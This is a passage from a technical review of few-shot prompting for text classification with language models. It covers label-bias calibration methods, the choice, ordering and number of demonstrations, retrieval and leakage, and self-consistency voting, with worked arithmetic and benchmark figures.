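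The gains were large where GPT-3 had performed poorly. On news topics with four demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On DBPedia without demonstrations, accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%, a larger gain than the 30-point maximum given in the paper's abstract. The model had little room to improve where it was already accurate. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%.

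The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs to make the estimate steadier. Even after calibration, however, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* that the accuracy of LLaMA models still depended heavily on the choice and order of demonstrations.

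The word "calibration" has another, older meaning in machine learning. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, calls a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Contextual calibration isn't designed to achieve this, and it can fix the choice of label while leaving the model far too confident.

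### Better estimates of the bias

Later methods mostly keep the rule of dividing by a reference and change where the reference comes from. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes three of them in the same form. Each chooses the label y with the largest p(y) / r(y), where r(y) is the reference:

| Method | Reference r(y) |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Probability of y for an empty input |
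| Domain-context calibration | Average probability of y over strings of random words from the task's own texts |
| Batch calibration | Average probability of y over a batch of real items |

Domain-context calibration deals with a bias that comes from the subject matter. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J strings of random words to classify as "neutral" or "hate". The model showed no preference when the words were ordinary English, but when they were drawn from a dataset of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although at least nearly half of those tweets were harmless. An input like "N/A" can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the tweets' vocabulary.

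Fei and colleagues therefore built 20 strings of random words from the test texts, each as long as an average item, and used the model's average label probabilities for these strings as the reference. The texts need no labels, and about 50 were enough for a stable estimate. Across 24 datasets, they report that macro F1 improved by an average of 20% for GPT-J, and by 18% for GPT-3 on a subset of the datasets. On three tweet datasets with strong domain bias, GPT-3 with eight demonstrations scored a macro F1 of 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the domain-context version. Without demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score on these datasets from 56.0 to 30.9.

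Replacing the label names with "X" and "Y" also removed the domain bias in the hate-speech task. But keeping "neutral" and "hate" and correcting for the bias gave the best results, presumably because meaningful names give the model useful information even though they also bias it.

Random words work less well when an item consists of two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The empty version has "N/A" for both the question and the answer. The two match, so the model leans towards "yes" for a reason that doesn't apply to real items. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration, which uses random words, lowered it to 65.6%.

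Zhou and colleagues' method, batch calibration, averages the model's scores over real, unlabelled test items instead of artificial inputs. Around ten items were enough for good results. With one demonstration per class, batch calibration raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S, and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration averaged 62.4% for PaLM 2-S, which was worse than no correction, and 77.8% for PaLM 2-L.

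In one of the 13 tasks, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had failed this task outright in 2020. PaLM 2-L also did little better than guessing at first, scoring 51.4%, but reached 64.8% after batch calibration. At least for this model, part of the failure came from a badly placed cut-off. But batch calibration also lowered PaLM 2-L's scores on two paraphrase tasks by about 3 points.

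Batch calibration also has a practical drawback, because an item's label can depend on which other items are in the batch. For this reason, *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats it as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix to deploy.

Reif and Schwartz estimate the bias from the demonstrations themselves. They remove one demonstration from the prompt, so that the model can't copy its label, and have the model classify its text using the others. They repeat this for each demonstration, average the probabilities separately for each true label, and then combine the averages, so that an uneven mix of labels doesn't distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method beat contextual and domain-context calibration on performance and bias, and it needs no extra data. The advantage was clearest for instruction-tuned models, which the older methods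 often failed to improve. Reif and Schwartz suspect that strings such as "N/A" are too unlike the inputs these models saw in instruction training.

### Measuring the bias directly

A correction can raise accuracy and still leave a lot of bias behind, so Reif and Schwartz also measured bias separately. Their first measure uses the model's probabilities:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ | average probability of label y − 1/K |

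The sum runs over all K labels, and the average gives every true class equal weight. The second measure, relative standard deviation (RSD), is the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies divided by overall accuracy.

BiasScore and RSD can give very different results. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every item of a balanced yes-or-no task, its BiasScore is only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so its accuracy is 100% on the "yes" items and 0% on the "no" items, and its RSD is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

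On 279 tasks, Llama 2 models with two demonstrations or fewer had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions averaged around 0.9. With eight demonstrations, the average fell to about 0.4, and adding more hardly lowered it further. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. RSD also rises when one class is harder to recognise than another, so a high RSD isn't proof of label bias.

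### Label bias in newer models

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families, half base and half instruction-tuned. They measured bias as the share of a model's answers that would have to change for it to give each answer as often as that answer is correct. On yes-or-no questions, all the models leaned moderately towards "No". When asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they leaned strongly towards "neither", and one Llama 3.1 8B model never answered "contradicts".

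Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased, but the improvement depended on the task. On reading-comprehension questions, the bias was 0.410 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.131 for the instruction-tuned version. On SNLI, one of the two sentence-pair datasets, it was 0.333 for the base model and 0.305 for the instruction-tuned version.

Bhatt and Ivanova also compared older corrections with their own, RBCorr, which takes the average log-probability of each answer on 100 labelled items, with equal numbers from each class, and subtracts it from the scores of new items. The accuracies in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with two demonstrations, were as follows (the corrected figures add the reported changes to the uncorrected ones):

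| Task and version | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, base | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Reading comprehension, tuned | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, base | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, tuned | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Social-science exam, base | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| Social-science exam, tuned | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.9 |

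The gains are much smaller for the tuned model, which has less bias to remove on some tasks and still performs poorly on sentence pairs after correction. On the four-choice exam questions, the base model had almost no bias (0.038) before contextual calibration, which raised it to 0.386. A model's output on an empty question is probably a poor guide to how it chooses between four real options.

A correction also has to be re-estimated for each model, prompt format and dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model, prompt format or dataset to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only about 10% of transfers between models or between prompts succeeded, and 22% of those between datasets. When a system picks new demonstrations for every item, the bias may change each time. *Surprise Calibration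 for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that separate estimates for every query can require too much computation, but that ignoring the changes can hurt performance.

Most of the evidence on the largest recent models comes from their answers, not their probabilities. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two people, shown in random order, in a persuasion scenario. Twelve models picked the first person 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to even. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models, picked the second person 60% to 65.5% of the time.

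In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercial and open models to rate film reviews from 1 ("very negative") to 5 ("very positive"), then reversed the numbering in the instructions and demonstrations. The class should have stayed the same, but it changed for 8.5% of reviews with GPT-5.4 and for 19.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of these changes could be random, since repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 changed 5% of GPT-5.4's answers. At that temperature, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than a plain repeat did for six of the ten models. The test measures sensitivity to the numbering, not which class a model prefers. Contextual calibration didn't help here either. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and slightly increased the number of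 changed answers.

A preference for particular classes is easier to see in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), which compares labels from language models and from people on 500 Bengali social media posts. The models put an average of 357 posts in the topic "Other", against 291 for the human annotators. They labelled a quarter as many posts sarcastic as the annotators did, and a fifth as many hateful. These counts fit a bias towards safe, neutral labels, but the models may also have missed sarcasm because they didn't understand it. The counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

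The evidence on whether reasoning reduces these biases is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice prompts made nearly every model's performance more even across the answer letters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that, for economic choices, explaining the choice first increased the preference for one position in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In a fourth, Qwen3-8B, it reversed the direction of the preference and made it stronger. In the film-review experiment and four similar ones, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode made answers less sensitive to the position of the demonstrations but 9.4 points more sensitive to reversed numbering. All three experiments concern the position or numbering of the options, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a model less inclined to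 favour a label such as "neutral" in ordinary text classification.

### When the classes are unequal

Contextual calibration treats an even split across the labels as the right answer for an empty input. This is reasonable when the classes are equally common, as they are in many benchmarks, but real data are often unbalanced. In the Bengali sample, people put 291 of the 500 posts in "Other" and 20 in "Technology".

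If the true share of each class is known, each corrected score can be multiplied by its class's share. This treats the scores as the evidence from the text alone. In the earlier example, the corrected scores were 0.89 for "Positive" and 1.18 for "Negative". If 90% of reviews are positive, they become 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.80 and 1.18 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the decision changes back to "Positive". An evaluator who cares about macro F1 might still prefer to assume equal shares, because that makes the classifier less likely to miss the rare class.

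Batch calibration is more exposed to this problem because it treats a real majority as bias. Suppose a model gives 90 positive reviews an average probability of 0.9 of being positive, and gives 10 negative reviews an average of 0.1. The average across the batch is 0.82, which becomes the new cut-off when there are two classes. A positive review with a probability of 0.75 would then count as negative, although the uncorrected model classified it correctly. The leave-one-out method and RBCorr avoid this error by using known labels to weight the classes equally. Their corrected scores are still based on an even split between classes unless the evaluator adds the true shares.

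Anyone with about a hundred labelled items can avoid much of this by choosing the cut-off on a development set with the same mix of classes as the real data. Corrections that need no labels are most useful when no such set exists.

### When the probabilities are hidden

All these methods need a fixed list of labels and a probability for each one, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias of closed models by sampling many answers at a high temperature, but expect this to be less precise. With 100 samples, an estimate of 61.8% Positive for "N/A" would be uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points either way. The evaluator would also have to sample each real item many times to score it. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.999, a hundred samples will usually all be the same, and the evaluator can't tell from them how close the decision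 was.

Evaluators who see only the final answers can still compare how often the model and human annotators give each label. The comparison can suggest that the model favours some labels, but without scores evaluators cannot move the cut-off. They can only change the prompt or its demonstrations.

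## Choosing, ordering and counting the examples

Changing the demonstrations means deciding which labelled items to show, in what order and how many. Trying every possibility is rarely practical. Eight labelled items allow 109,600 prompts if a prompt may contain any number of them in any order, and ten allow nearly ten million. (Ma and colleagues report more than a million for eight items, but their formula gives 109,600.) Evaluators therefore use rules of thumb or search a small part of the possibilities.

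### Which examples to show

The simplest method is to draw examples at random from a pool of labelled items and show the same ones with every test item. Its main weakness is that it can miss rare classes. If a class makes up 4% of the pool, as "Technology" did in the Bengali sample, eight random examples will miss it 72% of the time.

Class-balanced sampling gives every class the same number of examples. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, cycled through the classes, taking one example at a time, until they had enough. Judging by Reif and Schwartz's results, including every class matters more than exact balance.

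With 77 classes and room for five examples, no fixed set can cover every class. Retrieval gets around this by choosing new examples for each test item, namely the labelled items most similar to it. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, which works like this:

1. Convert every labelled text in the pool into a vector, a list of numbers. This happens only once.
2. Convert the test item into a vector in the same way.
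3. Compute the cosine similarity between the test item's vector a and each pool vector b, which is a·b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.
4. Take the K most similar texts, with their labels, and put them in the prompt.
5. Run the model, then return to step 2 for the next test item.

The vectors can come from an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, or from TF-IDF, which only counts words. TF-IDF gives each word in a text the weight

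weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the pool and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a bank has 1,000 labelled messages, of which 400 contain "card" and four contain "swallowed". In "The machine swallowed my card", "card" gets a weight of 0.9 and "swallowed" gets 5.5, so the search favours the few other messages about swallowed cards. It would give little credit to "The ATM kept my debit card", which an embedding model should recognise as the same complaint.

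Neither TF-IDF vectors nor embeddings are always better. Tang and colleagues classified software requirements with seven models, and TF-IDF worked best for all but the smallest, which did best with random examples. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, classified illegal advertising from search engines and Twitter. With Mistral 7B, embeddings did as well as word matching or slightly better. The results may differ because software requirements use a fairly fixed technical vocabulary, while the advertisements came in several languages and often disguised their wording.

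### When retrieval helps

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, compared 12 prompting and selection methods for classifying requests to automated assistants, using five open models and five examples per prompt. Their method ranks examples by TF-IDF similarity and text length, but length had almost no influence, so the method is close to plain TF-IDF retrieval. The table shows accuracy in percent on Banking77, which has 77 kinds of banking request, and CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request from ten subject areas.

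| Model | Banking77, random | Banking77, retrieved | CLINC150, random | CLINC150, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.1 | 81.1 | 8.0 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.0 | 80.0 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 90.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 67.3 | 87.9 | 77.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.9 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 84.6 |

Retrieval helped in nine of the ten comparisons, and it helped the weakest model most. Part of the reason is that retrieval often puts the correct label in the prompt, so the model only has to pick it out. If each example independently shares the test item's label with probability p, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. That is about 6% for random examples from 77 equally common classes, and 97% if each retrieved example has an even chance of sharing the label.

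The exception in the table is GPT-OSS-20B on CLINC150, where retrieval lowered accuracy by 7 points. Wang and Jia attribute this to requests that share words but belong to different classes, such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer". The other CLINC150 results fit this explanation. With random examples, the four newer models ranged from 66.2% to 91.6%, but with retrieved examples they all scored between 79.0% and 84.6%. We would expect this if the models were mostly copying a label from the retrieved examples, since their accuracy would then depend more on the search than on their own ability. Letting the retrieved examples vote on the label without a language model would help check this. None of the 12 methods included this check, so it isn't clear how much the models added.

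In Wu and colleagues' experiments, retrieval helped most when the prompt had few examples or the task had many classes. On the two-class task (illegal or harmless), its advantage over random examples was largest with eight examples or fewer and shrank once there were about 32. On a 13-class version, the advantage persisted at every number of examples they tested.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Choosing the nearest examples can fill the prompt with near-duplicates. If 50 customers sent the same complaint with small changes, the five nearest examples may all be versions of it, and five help the model little more than one would. Skipping any candidate that is almost identical to an example already chosen solves this.

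The nearest examples may also all have the same label. This does harm only if the label is wrong, because the prompt then contains no example of the correct class, and Liu's experiments showed how strongly small models can follow a label that all the demonstrations share. When there are few classes, the nearest examples can be retrieved from each class separately. Tang and colleagues combined retrieval with class balancing for a similar reason. Retrieving examples from every class isn't possible with 77 classes, but the instructions can at least list all the labels to show the model the other possible answers.

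The most serious problem for an evaluator is leakage, which occurs when the pool contains test items or close copies of them. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so retrieval will always find it. Wu and colleagues hid a copy of the test item, with its correct label, among as many as 127 random examples. Three of the four model families still had near-perfect accuracy with 128 examples in the prompt. The models only had to find the copy and repeat its label, so such a score measures lookup rather than classification.

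Removing exact copies from the pool is not enough if the same advertiser posts slightly different versions of one text, or if one long document supplies both a pool item and a test item. Keeping everything from one author, document or campaign on the same side of the split is safer. Help from repeated items is legitimate only if the classifier will also encounter repeats in use. Splitting the data by date, with older items in the pool, is a fair way to test that.

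Similar examples can also be unhelpful for reasons unrelated to their labels. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, on difficult reasoning problems, replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer and distracted the model from the problem it had to solve. This risk is lower for short labelled texts, but perhaps not for long documents.

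Retrieval also makes it easy to understate how many labels a method needs. Wu and colleagues report that prompting matched fine-tuning with "22x fewer labeled examples", because 200 demonstrations gave an F1 of 0.943, close to the 0.948 of a model fine-tuned for one pass on 4,480 examples. But they retrieved a new set of 200 for every test item, from training data that also contained 4,480 items. Each prompt contains fewer examples, though people may still have to label just as many.

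### Putting the examples in order

Since order alone could make or break a GPT-3 prompt, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for a way to find good orders without extra labelled data. They noticed that most bad orders made the model give nearly every item the same label, so they searched for orders that produced a more even mix. Their search has four steps:

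1. Take a few labelled examples and write out every possible order. Four examples have 24.
2. Put each order in a prompt and let the model continue the text, so that it invents new examples in the same style. Pool these texts and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Use each order to classify all the invented texts.
4. Score each order by the entropy of its answers and keep the orders with the highest scores.

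The score, which Lu and colleagues call global entropy, is

GlobalE = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of invented texts that received label y. Suppose there are two labels and 24 invented texts. An order that labels 12 texts positive and 12 negative scores 1, the maximum. An order that labels 23 positive and one negative scores 0.25, so the search rejects it.

GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 66.8% on film reviews across the different orders of the examples. The four orders with the highest entropy averaged 81.8%, and the four best orders, chosen with the true labels, averaged 86.1%. Over 11 classification datasets and six sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, choosing orders by entropy gave an average relative improvement of 13%. The largest GPT-3 gained less. Its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on film reviews and rose from 71.2% to 76.3% on a task that separates subjective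 from objective sentences.

The method needs only the model's final answers, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Unlabelled real texts, if available, could presumably replace the invented ones. But an even mix of answers can still be wrong, because a model that guesses at random also scores close to 1. The search also favours the wrong orders when some classes are more common than others, a weakness it shares with contextual calibration.

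Ma and colleagues use a similar idea to choose and order examples at the same time. They start with an empty prompt and find the example that makes the model's answer to "N/A" most even across the labels. They then add examples to the front one at a time, each time picking the one that evens out the answer most, and stop when no example improves it. With eight candidates, this takes at most 36 tests, compared with 109,600 for testing every possible selection and order.

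### How much order matters in later models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of the order and choice of examples separately. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in the same ten orders, making 100 prompts. To measure the effect of order, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten orders of each set, then averaged it over the sets. To measure the effect of choice, they calculated the standard deviation over the ten sets for each order, then averaged it over the orders.

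The average spread was 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for choice, or about 2 percentage points each. Most of the models were open, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The only GPT-5 model was GPT-5-nano, the smallest in the family. Its spread was slightly larger for order (0.0234) than for choice (0.0198). These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Li and colleagues conclude that the order of examples deserves as much attention as their choice. This is fair for their set-up, but every set in the classification tasks contained exactly two examples per class. Ordinary random sampling can leave out a class, which would make choice matter more. Both figures also include effects specific to one combination of examples and order, so they don't show that some orders are good in general.

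Some gains are far larger than the 2-point averages. On DBPedia, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% over random orders, while the best order reached 64.3%. Most models on the same dataset gained a few points from the best order.

Li and colleagues then used a development set to choose an order. They tested up to 128 random orders on 1,000 labelled items and kept the most accurate one. Trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the classification accuracy of the order that did best on the test set. Using more than about 250 development items brought little further benefit.

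The 98% makes the search look more useful than it is, because an average order already achieves most of the best order's score. Across the 12 models and three classification datasets with detailed results, the average order scored 54.2%, the chosen order 58.8% and the best order 59.8%. The search with all 128 orders gained 4.6 points on average. In one case, Gemma 7B on DBPedia, the chosen order did slightly worse than the average one.

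Good orders did not carry over between datasets when Li and colleagues tested eight worked examples on two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The best order for GSM8K scored 14.5% on MATH, no better than the 14.8% of an average order, while the best order found on MATH itself scored 18.8%. This isn't surprising, since the two prompts contained different problems and shared only a rule for shuffling them. A classification prompt could at least keep the same pattern of labels, but Li and colleagues didn't test transfer between classification datasets. Good orders also failed to carry over between the older models that Lu and colleagues tested. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down.

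Using more examples can make their order matter less. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the same examples for Mistral 7B on the two-class task, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. On the 13-class task, it stayed between about 0.013 and 0.018 regardless of the number of examples. Lu and colleagues found no such reduction in GPT-2, so the benefit may depend on the model.

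Wu and colleagues also found that grouping examples by class lowered accuracy in prompts with 32 or more examples, probably because of recency bias. Mixing the classes avoids this without extra work. With retrieval, the examples change for every item, so there is no single order to tune, and the evaluator needs a fixed rule for arranging them.

### How many examples to use

The case for using many examples is strongest when there are many classes. To show each class once, a prompt needs 77 examples if it sorts banking requests into 77 kinds, but only two for a yes-or-no question. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of prompts with hundreds of examples. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found large gains, and Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept rising as examples were added, especially on tasks with many classes.

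Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 using prompts with 0 to 128 examples, with ten random draws for each count. Most models stopped improving at about 16 to 32 examples on the two-class task but were still improving at 128 on the 13-class task.

Tang and colleagues found that adding examples can also make classification worse. They tested up to 160 retrieved examples on two collections of software requirements. On the larger one, PURE, the task was to separate functional requirements (what the software must do) from non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it must be). The performance of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

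On the full 12-class version of PROMISE, the smaller collection, DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples, but the performance of the two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B fell sharply. Llama 3.2 3B began assigning several classes to the same requirement, especially beyond 80 examples.

The number of classes alone doesn't determine whether adding examples helps. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving up to 128 examples when Wu and colleagues tested it on 13 kinds of advertisement, but declined when Tang and colleagues tested it on 12 kinds of requirement. Wu and colleagues list the base version of the model and drew examples at random, while Tang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version and retrieved the most similar examples first. With retrieval, each added example is less relevant than the ones before it, so the examples in a longer prompt are less relevant on average. Some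 of the decline that Tang and colleagues call "over-prompting" may come from this drop in relevance rather than from prompt length.

The best number of examples also seems to depend on what the model already knows. Tang and colleagues relabelled PROMISE to match a newer version of the industry standard that defines the classes, and every model then peaked with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training, which would leave less to learn from the examples. The relabelling also cut the number of classes from 12 to nine, which could itself explain the change.

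Tasks may also differ in how a model has to use the examples. *AdapShot* cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues that separates tasks where the model only needs to find a few similar examples from those where it has to learn from all of them. Models handled prompts of 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second. Matching a banking request to an earlier one looks like the first kind, while working out how annotators distinguished a promise from empty talk may be closer to the second.

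*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that using 250 to 400 examples instead of eight brought no overall gain on general mathematics and science questions, which models already handle well. The longer prompts also produced more formatting errors.

Stronger models often gain little even from the first few examples. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four on five classification datasets. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, four examples raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 13.6. The largest gains were on irony and sarcasm.

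Small experiments can misidentify the best number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni had five models classify news items into four classes, using 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. The best number was 0 for two models, 2 for two others and 8 for the fifth. But they used only one set of examples for each number and always sorted them by class. With one, two or three examples, at least one class had no example. The results therefore mix the effect of the number of examples with the effects of their choice and order.

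Macro F1 for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.866 with two examples to 0.553 with eight. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples overwhelmed the model, but an unlucky set or order of examples seems at least as likely. Repeating the test with several draws of examples would have helped to separate these explanations. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, because eight short news items take up well under 1% of the model's 128,000-token window. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite gained 5 and 4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 200 test items. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting differences of this size would take about 700 items.

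### A procedure for a fixed labelling budget

A researcher who can label 600 texts for a task with four classes could reasonably put 100 in the pool of possible examples, 250 in the development set and 250 in the test set. The development set is limited to 250 because Li and colleagues found that larger ones helped little. At 85% accuracy, a test set of 250 gives a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way.

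1. **Split the data.** Draw the test set at random from the texts that the classifier will meet in use. Keep near-copies, and texts from the same author or document, on the same side of the split. Don't use the test set again until the last step.

2. **Choose the number.** On the development set, run the prompt with no examples, then with 4, 8, 16 and 32. For each number above zero, use three random class-balanced draws, with the classes mixed, and average the results. This makes 13 runs. Pick the smallest number that does about as well as the best.

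3. **Choose the examples.** Using the same number, try retrieval from the pool, once with TF-IDF and once with embeddings, taking equally many examples from each class. Compare these two runs with the average of the random draws, and keep retrieval only if it is clearly better, since it makes the system more complicated and leakage more likely.

4. **Choose the order.** If a fixed set is good enough, take the best of the three draws and test 16 random orders of it. If retrieval won, skip this step and use one rule throughout, such as putting the most similar example last.

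5. **Test once.** Run the finished prompt on the 250 test items and report that score. With retrieval, the development items can join the pool first, which gives the search 350 candidates without any new labelling.

If every step is needed, this takes 31 runs on the development set, or 7,750 model calls, plus 250 calls for the test. Small differences between runs should count as ties. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on 10% of the development items, a gap of less than about 4 points between them could easily be due to chance. For a strong model with clear instructions, a prompt with no examples may well tie with the rest, and the researcher can then skip steps 3 and 4.

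The procedure uses all 600 labelled items, even if the final prompt shows only eight. The researcher builds the prompt with 350 and evaluates it on the other 250, so reporting only "eight-shot" would leave out most of the labelled data used.

With many classes, more of the budget should go to the pool. A hundred items can barely cover 77 kinds of banking request once, and retrieval can only draw on labelled examples. With only about 50 labels in total, a development set would be too small to be useful. The researcher could instead put eight class-balanced examples in the prompt and keep the other 42 labels for a rough test. If the classes are roughly equal in size, the researcher could also use unlabelled texts and the entropy score to rule out bad orders.

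## Reasoning before answering and voting over samples

Besides changing the demonstrations, an evaluator can have the model write out its reasoning before it gives a label, or run the same item several times and take the most common label. Evaluators often combine these methods. Reasoning can make each answer more likely to be right, while voting only reduces random variation between answers.

### Better answers and steadier answers

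Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In the few-shot form, each demonstration includes the steps:

```
Review: The popcorn was the best part.
Reasoning: Praising only the popcorn implies that the film was poor.
Label: Negative
```

The zero-shot form adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models need neither this instruction nor worked examples, because they learned in training to write long reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

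The reasoning has to come before the label. A model writes one token at a time, so nothing it writes after the label can change the label. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, used a prompt that asked for a sentiment and then a brief explanation, so the explanation could not affect the sentiment the model chose.

How much the answers vary depends on the temperature. If the model gives token i a raw score yᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

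pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 70% chance of labeling a review "Positive" and a 30% chance of labeling it "Negative". At a temperature of 2, the chances are 60% and 40%, and at 0.5 they are 84% and 16%. At temperatures close to 0, the model answers "Positive" almost every time.

Self-consistency makes use of this variation. The evaluator samples K answers to the same item at a temperature above 0, each with its own reasoning, and returns the label that occurs most often:

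ŷ = the label y with the largest Σₖ 1(yₖ = y)

Here yₖ is the label from sample k, and 1(…) counts 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

If the model gives one-word answers without reasoning, voting is mostly a waste of money. The label that wins over many samples is the most probable one, which a single call at temperature 0 already returns. If the model reasons first, the vote and the single call can give different labels. Suppose 40% of samples follow one line of reasoning that ends in "sarcastic", while two other lines, at 30% each, end in "sincere". The most likely line gives "sarcastic", but "sincere" wins the vote with 60%.

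### The arithmetic of voting

For a two-class task, let p be the chance that one sample gets an item right. A majority of five samples is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.7 for every item, a majority vote of five samples is right 83.7% of the time. But a classifier rarely has the same chance of success on every item. Suppose half the items have a 90% chance and the other half 40%. A single sample is then right 65.0% of the time and a vote of five 65.4%, so the four extra samples per item add only 0.4 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in percent as the number of samples grows.

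| Samples per item | Every item at 70% | Half at 90%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| 15 | 95.0 | 60.7 |
| No limit | 100 | 50 |

Voting makes the final label more likely to be the answer the model usually gives. For items the model labels correctly 90% of the time, voting corrects occasional errors. For items it labels correctly only 40% of the time, the usual answer is wrong, and a vote of five cuts the chance of a correct label to 31.7%. Voting therefore reduces random error but reinforces systematic error. For example, if a model usually labels conditional offers as empty talk while the annotators counted them as promises, taking more samples makes the wrong label more likely.

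With more than two classes, the correct label can win a plurality vote with fewer than half of the samples. For example, a label that appears in 40% of samples beats three others that appear in 20% each.

Guo and colleagues tested self-consistency on five classification datasets, without demonstrations and at a temperature of 0.9, with mixed results. When the models classified tweets as sarcastic or not, voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 58.6% with a single chain of reasoning to 69.5%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 50.1% to 39.1%, as expected when a model's most common answer is wrong on many items.

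How the votes split can be more useful than which label wins. In the example with 90% and 40% items, all five samples agree on about 34% of the items, and those labels are right 88.5% of the time, compared with 65.4% overall. A researcher could accept the unanimous labels and check the rest by hand. A subset of the unanimous labels also needs checking, because some will still be wrong.

### When written reasoning helps

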